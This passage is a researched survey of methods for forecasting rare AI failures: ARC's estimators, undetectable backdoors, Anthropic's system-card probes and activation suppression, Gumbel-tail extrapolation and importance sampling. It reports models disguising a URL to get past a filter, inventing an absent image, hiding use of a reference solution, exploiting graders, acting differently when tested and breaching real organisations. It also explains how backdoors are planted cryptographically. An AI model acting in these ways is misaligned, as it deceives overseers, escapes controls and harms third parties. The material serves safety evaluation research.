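Training is a more fundamental obstacle. High-order relationships between neurons are usually weak enough to ignore in a wide random network, but training can make a particular one important. Suppose neurons A and B each switch on half the time, independently, and C switches on whenever A and B are in the same state. Any two of the three are independent, so an estimator that tracks only pairs would put the chance of all three being on at one in eight, when it is actually one in four. Tracking third-order cumulants would correct this error, but a trained network might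 depend on relationships among dozens of neurons, and the number of possible combinations grows far too quickly to track them all.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to give the estimator advice about which relationships matter and to update that advice at each step of training, but it has no working example yet. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to solve simple ones would be a serious warning sign.

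Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a very small network to imitate another. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their accuracy guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics doubt that any method could predict a program's behaviour by analysing it. The best-known mathematical support for this doubt is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

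No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "harm". Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "harm". The new program would print the word only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

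The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still analyse particular ones, as they do when they prove that a piece of aircraft software never divides by zero. It also concerns exact answers, whereas ARC wants estimates that are accurate on average. The theorem applies equally to testing and analysis, so it is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

A neural network choosing its next token does not raise this difficulty, because it performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, and it accepts a limited number of inputs. In principle someone could try every input, but in practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. An AI agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes comes closer to the theorem's conditions. When the Alignment Research Center applies its principle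 to general-purpose programs, it avoids the problem by stopping each program after a million steps.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) identified a more relevant limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone change a model's output by secretly altering the input. They asked whether a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier could discover a backdoor in it.

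One of their constructions uses digital signatures, the codes that let a computer check who sent a message. The backdoor activates only on inputs that contain a valid signature, which nobody can feasibly produce without the secret key. A customer who can only run the classifier cannot feasibly find any input that it classifies differently from a version without the backdoor.

In another construction, which applies to certain simple networks with a layer of random weights, the dishonest company plants a backdoor by drawing those weights in a special way. Even a customer with white-box access, including all the weights and training data, cannot feasibly distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems are too hard for computers to solve.

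A correct estimate of the failure rate would not necessarily help this customer. The failure rate on ordinary inputs is close to zero because a valid signature almost never appears by chance. It becomes high only when someone with the key chooses the inputs, which is an extreme case of distribution shift.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, if their cryptographic assumptions hold, no practical method of inspecting finished weights can rule out backdoors in every network. Their examples need a trainer who hides the backdoor on purpose, so they do not show that ordinary training produces undetectable flaws by accident. They also do not show that all backdoors are undetectable.

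The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts a similar limit, noting that most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. This is partly why ARC's researchers want to watch training, when they could record structure before anything obscured it. That might work for a company examining its own model, but not for a customer who receives only the finished weights.

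### Proofs of safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which developers would prove that a system is safe, or at least prove an upper limit on its probability of causing harm. The framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that others can check.

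ARC's mechanistic estimates depend on assumptions such as independence, and when one of these is wrong, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of billions. A valid proof cannot go wrong in this way, because every step follows from the ones before it. However, proofs are much harder to produce, particularly for large networks.

The main objection is that a proof covers only the world model and the specification. If either is wrong, the system can cause harm without violating anything proved about it. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped on a freeway and caused a crash behind it. A proof that the car always stops when uncertain would have been true, but it would not have prevented the crash. To do that, the specification would have needed to cover freeways, and the world model to include the traffic behind the car.

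Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that these parts are hard to build, and their framework allows world models that include uncertainty. The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. Engineers can define what a correct sorting program does and prove that they have written one, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless conversation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also needs a specification, and its catastrophe detector acts as one. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, in which case even a perfect estimate of the detector's output would understate the danger. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the question of what to count as good behaviour the most neglected part of the agenda.

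The estimator also needs a description of the inputs that real users will send. Analysing the weights cannot determine how often people ask a chatbot about homework or relationships, so ARC accepts that somebody must measure this. On this account, it is safe to learn about the inputs from samples, but unsafe to learn about the model that way. Training has shaped the weights to look good to people and might have shaped them to deceive, but nothing has shaped users' questions to do either.

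This distinction is sensible for ordinary users but less convincing for attackers, who choose inputs to make a model fail and change them when a method stops working.

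## Anthropic's pre-release examinations of Claude's internals

Anthropic examines the activations of its new Claude models before releasing them and publishes the results in a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and risks. Most of the evidence in a system card still comes from watching what the model does in tests. Anthropic uses the evidence from activations mainly to judge how far the model's awareness of being tested undermines those tests.

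### How the practice grew

Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to see which features became more active on test prompts as training went on. It found a sharp increase in evaluation awareness on its alignment tests, so the model's good behaviour in those tests might have depended on recognising them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company made the same comparison for that model and found nothing as worrying. It also describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, a method the company had already used on Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

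By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic was also monitoring activations during training for signs of problems such as deception and cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes a new AI investigator that uses interpretability tools to examine suspicious transcripts for places where the activations don't fit the model's stated reasoning.

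Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. The two are versions of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for the general public, while Mythos 5 goes only to selected partners. Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of this model's post-training, whereas for Opus 4.8 it had monitored occasional samples of post-training transcripts.

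Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but it never rewarded a model for low probe scores. A model trained to lower a probe's score might learn to hide a behaviour from the probe without giving it up, which would make the probe useless for the pre-release examination.

### Suppressing the concept of a test

The suppression experiment works like the persona vectors that Anthropic uses for traits such as sycophancy, except that the vector represents being tested:

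1. Find the direction that stands for "this is a test" by comparing the model's activations on two similar prompts. In one pair, the first prompt describes the assistant as an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second describes it as an AI having a conversation.
2. Subtract a small multiple of this direction from the model's activations, at every layer, while it works.
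3. Rerun the behavioural tests. The main one is an automated audit, in which a second AI model plays the users and simulates the tools in a large set of scenarios. A third model scores the transcripts for deception, help with misuse and other bad behaviour.
4. Repeat the experiment with directions that have nothing to do with tests, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

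The last step is necessary because any disturbance to a network's activations might make it behave worse. An increase in bad behaviour counts as evidence about evaluation awareness only if it is larger than the increase these control directions cause.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of suppression | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Test-related directions that clearly reduced talk of testing and increased misaligned behaviour | 1 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
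| Largest increases | Helping with misuse, obeying harmful instructions from the operator | Helping with misuse, deception, omissions, reasoning that didn't match the answer | Accepting authorisation it couldn't verify, bypassing approval steps |
| Effect of control directions on misaligned behaviour | Much smaller | Smaller, in the same direction | Comparable or smaller |

Anthropic called the increases in bad behaviour modest for Opus 4.6. With the most effective direction suppressed, the model behaved badly more often than Opus 4.5 normally did, but less often than Sonnet 4.5 normally did. Its rate of bad behaviour stayed near zero in three staged scenarios that gave it the chance to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail someone. Its scores on biology questions, which might have risen if it had been deliberately underperforming in tests, didn't change significantly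 either.

More kinds of behaviour increased in Opus 4.8, but the suppression also made its output worse overall, which makes the result harder to interpret. Anthropic avoided this with Mythos 5 by suppressing the directions a tenth as strongly. However, some control directions then increased misaligned behaviour by a similar amount, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from losing the concept of a test. Self-preservation and power-seeking stayed rare in both models. The audits of these two models used 200 scenarios that Anthropic chose partly because they often made models mention testing, so the scores don't estimate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use.

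### Hidden misbehaviour or a way to recognise misuse

Anthropic offered two explanations of the Opus 4.6 result. One is that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, so it may help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. The other is that wondering about a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. A request for help with a criminal scheme may look staged because it is so blatant. A model that becomes cautious for this reason would be just as cautious with a real criminal who wrote the same words, so the ordinary test result would better predict its behaviour in use.

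The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the second explanation shouldn't be so difficult to test. One way would be to measure how active the test-related direction is when real users attempt misuse. If it is as active then as in the audits, the second explanation becomes more likely. Anthropic concluded in the Mythos 5 card that it couldn't yet make a similar comparison for high-stakes situations, because it had no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes. This should be less of an obstacle for everyday misuse, which real users presumably attempt all the time.

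The Opus 4.8 result fits the second explanation less well. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often still identified the problem with a request in its reasoning, but then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its final response. If the model needed the concept of a test to recognise misuse, suppressing that concept should have stopped it from noticing the problem. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Mythos 5 and suggested that evaluation awareness may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them. I think this favours the first explanation, though the damage to Opus 4.8's output and the strong effects of the control directions on Mythos 5 make that considerably uncertain.

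A third possibility is that the direction represents more than testing. Anthropic cites outside research suggesting that the direction from the "undergoing testing" prompts also affects how friendly and conversational a model is, and says its own experiments support this. A friendlier model might agree to more requests whether or not it suspected a test.

Suppression also doesn't remove evaluation awareness completely. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic used an activation oracle to look for awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't express. Suppression nearly eliminated the model's mentions of a test, but signs of unexpressed awareness remained fairly common. The experiment therefore shows how the model behaves with less awareness, and developers still have to extrapolate to how it would behave with none.

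### What the activations added to the transcripts

Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. In some of these cases, its activations indicated that it represented the action as a transgression while taking it.

In one test, the instructions prohibited direct internet access, and a filter blocked the model's first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would only check whether the network was reachable, but its next command disguised the web address so that the filter wouldn't recognise it. Anthropic read the activations at this point with a natural-language autoencoder, which described the command as a deliberate hack to get past the filter.

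An attentive reader could have told from the command alone that the model was evading the filter. The activations make it less likely that the model had misunderstood the rule. This matters for prediction because a clearer rule should fix a misunderstanding, but may not help if the model represents its action as breaking the rule and carries on.

Other readings revealed things that the transcript barely hinted at:

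- A user asked Mythos 5 about an image that was missing from the conversation, and the model described it in detail. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned fabrication. Opus 4.8 did something similar while a feature for missing attachments was active.
- Mythos 5 abandoned a search that was supposed to be exhaustive after a single step. Its activations suggested that it was running out of tokens, when it had 2.43 million left.
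- A probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a coding task in which Mythos 5 had found the reference solution in the project's history and used it. Its final report didn't mention this.

Anthropic warns that these descriptions can contain invented details, and that a concept can be active without influencing what the model does. In one conversation, an investigator asked Mythos 5 to consent to retraining that would limit its freedom. The model calmly declined and said it wouldn't sabotage anything, but the descriptions of its activations included references to weighing sabotage. Since the whole conversation was about resisting retraining, the descriptions may only have reflected the topic. Anthropic's caution is justified, because a natural-language autoencoder did not improve an AI forecaster's accuracy in the contest run by Karvonen and colleagues.

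The readings also showed a difference between training and use. During training, a grader scores the model's work, and the model can learn to think about what the grader will reward. In about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled for Opus 4.8, the activations contained signs of such thinking although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned a grader. In 0.5% of all sampled episodes, the model appeared to adapt its behaviour to exploit the grader.

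Anthropic followed this up with a version of Mythos 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of a grader in certain coding tasks, the model declared less often how well it was following instructions, and its reward fell. The model rarely showed signs of thinking about a grader in transcripts of employees' real work. A developer could reasonably forecast from this that some habits the grader had rewarded would be weaker in real use. But when Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common even though grader awareness fell only modestly, so other differences between training and use must matter too.

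### Outside criticisms

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic states some verdicts in the model's alignment assessment more confidently than its methods justify. According to the post, monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning that the model doesn't write out, Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and the AI graders come largely from the same model family as Opus 4.8. The post doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

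Anthropic had largely conceded the first point. It said the 5% figure was a sign that reading the chain of thought may not be enough to detect grader awareness, and that the true rate could be higher.

The second criticism is harder to settle because the methods for measuring awareness give different results. In the Mythos 5 card, published twelve days after the one for Opus 4.8, Anthropic compared probes, the natural-language autoencoder, and asking the model afterwards how likely it was that a transcript came from a test. All three methods showed high awareness in the audit as a whole, but the correlations between them were small. Tests built from employees' real coding sessions looked much like real use on the probes but clearly different from it on the other two methods, so an evaluator who had only the probes would have concluded that these tests were realistic.

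Explicit mentions of testing are an even weaker measure, since Anthropic believes they understate the true rate. In June, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 made such mentions significantly more often than earlier models.

The criticism about graders also applies to Mythos 5. Mythos Preview judged the audit transcripts, and the two investigators were Mythos 5 and a version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked for favouritism by asking Mythos 5 to grade examples of bad behaviour, sometimes telling it that Claude had produced them and sometimes naming another company's model. The scores showed no significant bias, which is evidence against favouritism but doesn't rule out shared blind spots. If two Claude models both fail to see what is wrong with an action, they will grade it leniently regardless of which model they think took it.

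Anthropic also had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. The model judged the draft fair and accurate. Anthropic broadly agreed, but thought the review was slightly more positive than the model's own list of concerns justified. Outside testers are a better check on blind spots that Anthropic and its model share. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design among the evaluators that tested that model before its September release.

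### The risk judgements and the July disclosure

Anthropic's overall judgements changed little over the year. In February, it wrote that some misaligned behaviours had increased in Opus 4.6 but that none "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". In May, it judged that catastrophic risks from deploying Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations". In June, it again called alignment risk low but noted that the general release of Fable 5 created new ways for harm to arise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, also describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

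For Mythos 5, Anthropic explained why it still trusted its tests although the model could recognise many of them:

- It had realistic internal data for some of the scenarios that worried it most, such as a model tampering with its own safeguards.
- Earlier Claude models had behaved in use broadly as the tests had suggested.
- Suppressing evaluation awareness had changed behaviour only to a limited extent.
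- More speculatively, an extreme situation might look like a test to the model even if it were real.

Only the third reason is based on white-box evidence. The second depends on watching earlier models in use and assuming that a similar new model will behave similarly.

On 30 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the evaluations back to April. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems earlier the same month.

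Anthropic had seen the general tendency before the disclosure. In May, it reported that Opus 4.8 took reckless and destructive actions substantially less often than Opus 4.7. In June, it reported that Mythos 5 sometimes interpreted its permissions too generously or probed the limits of its test environments when the task didn't require it. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found Mythos 5 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The activation readings also indicated that the model could represent such an action as forbidden and still take it. Someone who had read these findings could have predicted that Mythos 5 would occasionally go beyond its limits in a cybersecurity test.

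That is still not enough to predict a breach of a real organisation, which also required a mistake in how people had set up the evaluation. Examining a model's activations could not have revealed that mistake. A rate per completion also doesn't indicate how serious each case will be. At 0.01%, a million completions would include 100 cases, and their consequences would depend largely on what the model could access at the time.

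The suppression experiments also mainly test whether a model that recognises a test behaves better than it would in use. A misconfigured evaluation creates the opposite danger, that a model treats real systems as part of a test and is less careful with them. The Mythos 5 card contains a hint of this. A version of the model without the usual safety training justified helping with a dangerous biology task partly on the grounds that the task appeared to be an evaluation. This doesn't settle whether similar reasoning contributed to the breaches, but an experiment that only suppresses the concept of a test can't estimate the danger.

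It is hard to treat the June assessment as a failed forecast because some of the breaches may already have happened by then. Anthropic reported in June that its monitoring, which covered most internal traffic and included evaluation transcripts, had found no overtly malicious actions by Mythos 5. If that model had already breached an organisation, the monitoring either didn't cover the incident or didn't classify it as malicious.

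The breaches are consistent with the judgement that catastrophic risk was low, because breaking into three organisations falls far short of what Anthropic means by a catastrophe. But that judgement was not a forecast about incidents of this size, and a company deciding whether to give Claude access to its network would have needed such a forecast. In September, Anthropic said it had extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. It reported that Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to act outside the limits it was given.

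## Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A company that tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions and sees no failures can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, by the 3/N rule. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a test of that size. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, measure how close each question came to producing a failure, then extrapolate to the much larger number of questions the public will ask. The method suits failures too rare to appear in a test, whereas OpenAI forecasts more common ones by replaying past conversations. The method requires running the model, unlike ARC's estimates from the weights.

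### Elicitation probability

The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model's response to that exact query shows a given behaviour. Suppose the behaviour is complying with a harmful request, and its elicitation probability is one in a billion for one request and one in 100 for another. A tester who collects one response to each request will almost certainly see two refusals. A tester who collects 1,000 responses to each will see the model comply with the second request about ten times and with the first not at all. Repeated sampling therefore distinguishes queries that look equally safe when each is sampled only once.

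Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a test can miss when it collects only one response to each request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. They first collected one response to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. Then they sampled 10,000 responses to each request and had another model grade them.

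| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the grader. A grader that wrongly labelled one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful would flag about 63% of requests even if the model always refused. Olmo's figure is only 17.9%, so the grader probably makes mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses, but some of the flagged requests may still be false alarms.

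### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three risks for a model that will receive n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. It counts queries that regularly produce the behaviour, whereas a behaviour rate can count individual responses.
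- Aggregate risk is the probability that the behaviour occurs at least once if the model answers each query once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ enormously. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5 is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that people who ask enough questions can be likely to get a harmful answer even when no single question reliably produces it.

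### The Gumbel-tail method

The worst of 100,000 queries will probably be worse than anything in a test of 1,000, so a developer has to extrapolate. The Gumbel-tail method does this as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries reached each one. In a test of 1,000 queries, one in 1,000 reached the highest score and one in 100 reached the tenth highest.
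4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln(share) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. For n queries in use, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). This is the forecast of worst-query risk.

The team uses the same line for the other two forecasts. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries at which the line crosses the threshold. To forecast aggregate risk, the team simulates many queries, drawing ordinary elicitation probabilities from the test results and extreme ones from the line.

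The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, including the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight when plotted this way. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with scaling laws. They treat searching through more queries as a kind of optimisation, and −ln p as the loss it reduces. The analogy is only suggestive, so the method should be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

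In practice, the line means that every tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln p by the same proportion. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10^-6 among 100 queries and 10^-4 among 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a reduction of one third, and the forecast continues at that pace:

| Queries | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
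| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 responses would expect the worst query out of 100,000 to produce a failure about once in 60 attempts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each topic, the team chose one sentence containing harmful information and calculated the probability that the model would respond with exactly that sentence. This takes one run per query, because the model assigns a probability to each token and these can be multiplied together. The method can measure extremely small probabilities, but it doesn't count responses that give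 the same information in other ways.

The team made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. Log error is the number of powers of ten between a forecast and the true value, so an error of 1.7 means the forecast is off by a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 means a factor of about 250.

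| Result | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average log error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average log error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average log error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For behaviour frequency, the team calculated the probability of a single revealing keyword, because the probabilities of whole sentences were too small to cross the thresholds. For aggregate risk, the team used 1,000 queries to forecast the risk across as many as 500,000.

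The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error was calculated over the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method doesn't provide uncertainty estimates, so a developer couldn't tell in advance which forecasts would be badly wrong. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the method's average log error by 0.68, compared with only 0.08 for the baseline.

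The baseline did worse because most queries reveal little about the most dangerous ones. It also underestimated the risk more often and by a larger margin, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real misuse. The team sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained the keyword. The forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. When the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in the larger set, the team correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

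These results are encouraging, but the forecasts required many responses. Sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 test queries takes 100,000 responses, ten times as many as a model would give if it answered all 10,000 queries in the forecast period once.

The researchers also forecast misaligned actions when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Companies that build on a chatbot give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about its role. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for fields such as sales and medicine. Under each one, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. The system prompts replaced queries, and the elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned option.

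The Gumbel-tail method's average error in worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Its advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The two methods did about equally well on scores that combined ten questions. For behaviour frequency, the Gumbel-tail method did much better, with a log error of 1.05 against 4.10. The team acknowledges that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

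### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it under distribution shift, though they suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. They also assume that users don't adapt, but real attackers reword a request after a refusal, and ordinary users sometimes do too.

Angell and colleagues had Grok 3, a model from xAI, reword harmful requests 25 times each without trying to defeat any safeguards. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 responses to the original and 100 to the rewording they estimated to be most harmful. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A forecast based only on people's first attempts could therefore be far too low for people who keep rewording their requests.

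Someone also has to name the behaviour and find a way to grade it, so the method could not have forecast emergent misalignment before anyone had discovered it.

The extrapolation may also fail over longer ranges. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three powers of ten, because testing larger ranges would have cost too much. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending a line fitted to ten points across six powers of ten. The line also implies that the highest elicitation probability approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. That could be wrong for a behaviour that stays rare however people ask, for instance because the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

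The team suggests continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast. This would reduce distribution shift because the measurements would use real queries.

### Sampling rare responses and correcting for it

Angell and colleagues tackle the cost of measuring elicitation probabilities with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton had used it to search for inputs that trigger a rare output. Here the input stays fixed, and the search is for rare responses to it:

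1. Create an unsafe version of the model. For harmful requests, the team finds the direction in the model's activations that represents refusal and partly removes it.
2. Keep this version close to the original by blending the two models' next-token probabilities, or by letting the original take over after a certain number of tokens. The team chooses the settings using a tenth of the requests.
3. Sample responses from the unsafe version and have a grader label them.
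4. Weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version.

If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing response x, q(x) is the unsafe version's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, then the estimate from k responses is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was a thousandth as likely to write each of them. The original's estimated rate of harmful responses is then 200 × 0.001/1,000, or 0.02%. A thousand responses from the original would probably contain no harmful ones.

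Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and that about 500 are enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, which the team tested on 20 leading questions each. It requires access to the weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

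The checks don't cover the smallest estimates. For example, the team estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million attempts, but 19% of the time when the question was reworded. The 19% estimate is easy to check, but the one-in-a-million estimate isn't, because the comparison used only 10,000 ordinary responses per request and left out requests for which none of those responses was harmful.

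The team also used its estimates to forecast the worst-query risk of queries it had set aside. If F is the share of tested queries with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. These forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so nearly all of the "new" queries reworded requests they had already tested. The formula also gives zero for any threshold that no tested query exceeded, so forecasting beyond that point still requires an extrapolation such as the Gumbel-tail method. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

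### PosteriorBench

Importance sampling works well only if the altered model's rare responses resemble the original's. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), led by the research organisation Transluce, tested this for a range of methods. The methods try to reproduce the posterior, which is the distribution of a model's responses given that they show a certain behaviour.

To find out what this distribution looks like, the team collected a billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model, with 50 million for each of 20 real user prompts. It searched them for seven behaviours that software can recognise from the text alone, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character. It used the results to build 21 tasks, in which the probability of the behaviour ranged from about 10^-5 to 10^-1. A successful method had to produce the behaviour in at least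 10% of its responses. The team then measured whether the method covered the forms that the behaviour takes in the original model, and whether the original model might plausibly write the method's examples.

No method gave faithful results with few runs of the model. Giving the model a special system prompt or steering its activations took fewer runs, but these methods stopped improving much after about 100,000. Fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour eventually gave better results, but it took about a million runs just to match the other methods. Most of those runs are used to find examples, which the methods are supposed to avoid.

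How well steering worked depended heavily on the behaviour. It always produced enough swearing but never enough mentions of goblins. Even when it succeeded, the responses could be unrealistic. Asked what "get sandbagged" means, the original model very occasionally swore in the middle of an explanation, whereas the steered model produced near-gibberish with a swear word in it. Angell and colleagues may have had better results partly because they mainly studied refusal, which a single direction in the activations can largely switch off. Their technique of blending an altered model with the original did improve every method that Xun and colleagues combined it with.

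The tasks are simpler than anything a developer would worry about, but the methods did no better on harder versions. The methods that need little compute were still inaccurate on two models with about 30 billion parameters. On longer responses involving encouragement of suicide or false claims to have a body, every method did worse than on the main benchmark.

Xun and colleagues also used the samplers to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. The best estimates came from fine-tuning with the largest budget, about 4 million runs, and were typically wrong by a factor of four. A developer with that budget would get a better estimate by generating ordinary responses and counting how many show the behaviour. Three million responses would contain about 30 examples of a behaviour with a probability of 10^-5, enough to estimate that probability to within about 20%.

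*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling from the original model, rather than an altered one, and giving more of the budget to partial responses that seem likely to lead to the rare behaviour. This requires a way to recognise such responses early. Xun and colleagues point out that many behaviours provide no early sign, since an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't.

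The best low-compute methods in PosteriorBench were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90, and inaccurate samplers mostly underestimated the probability. These errors would carry over into a Gumbel-tail forecast. In the earlier example, if a sampler underestimated both starting probabilities by a factor of 20, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to about 0.16%.

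## OpenAI's simulated deployments

A developer can count a failure instead of extrapolating if it is common enough to appear in a few hundred thousand responses and those responses come from conversations like the ones the public will have. OpenAI gets such conversations by replaying old ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this deployment simulation and compares the method's forecasts with what OpenAI's models did after release. The forecasts were usually right about the direction of large changes, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that a new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

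### How the method works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample past conversations. Researchers choose user messages at random from recent use of the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard what followed.
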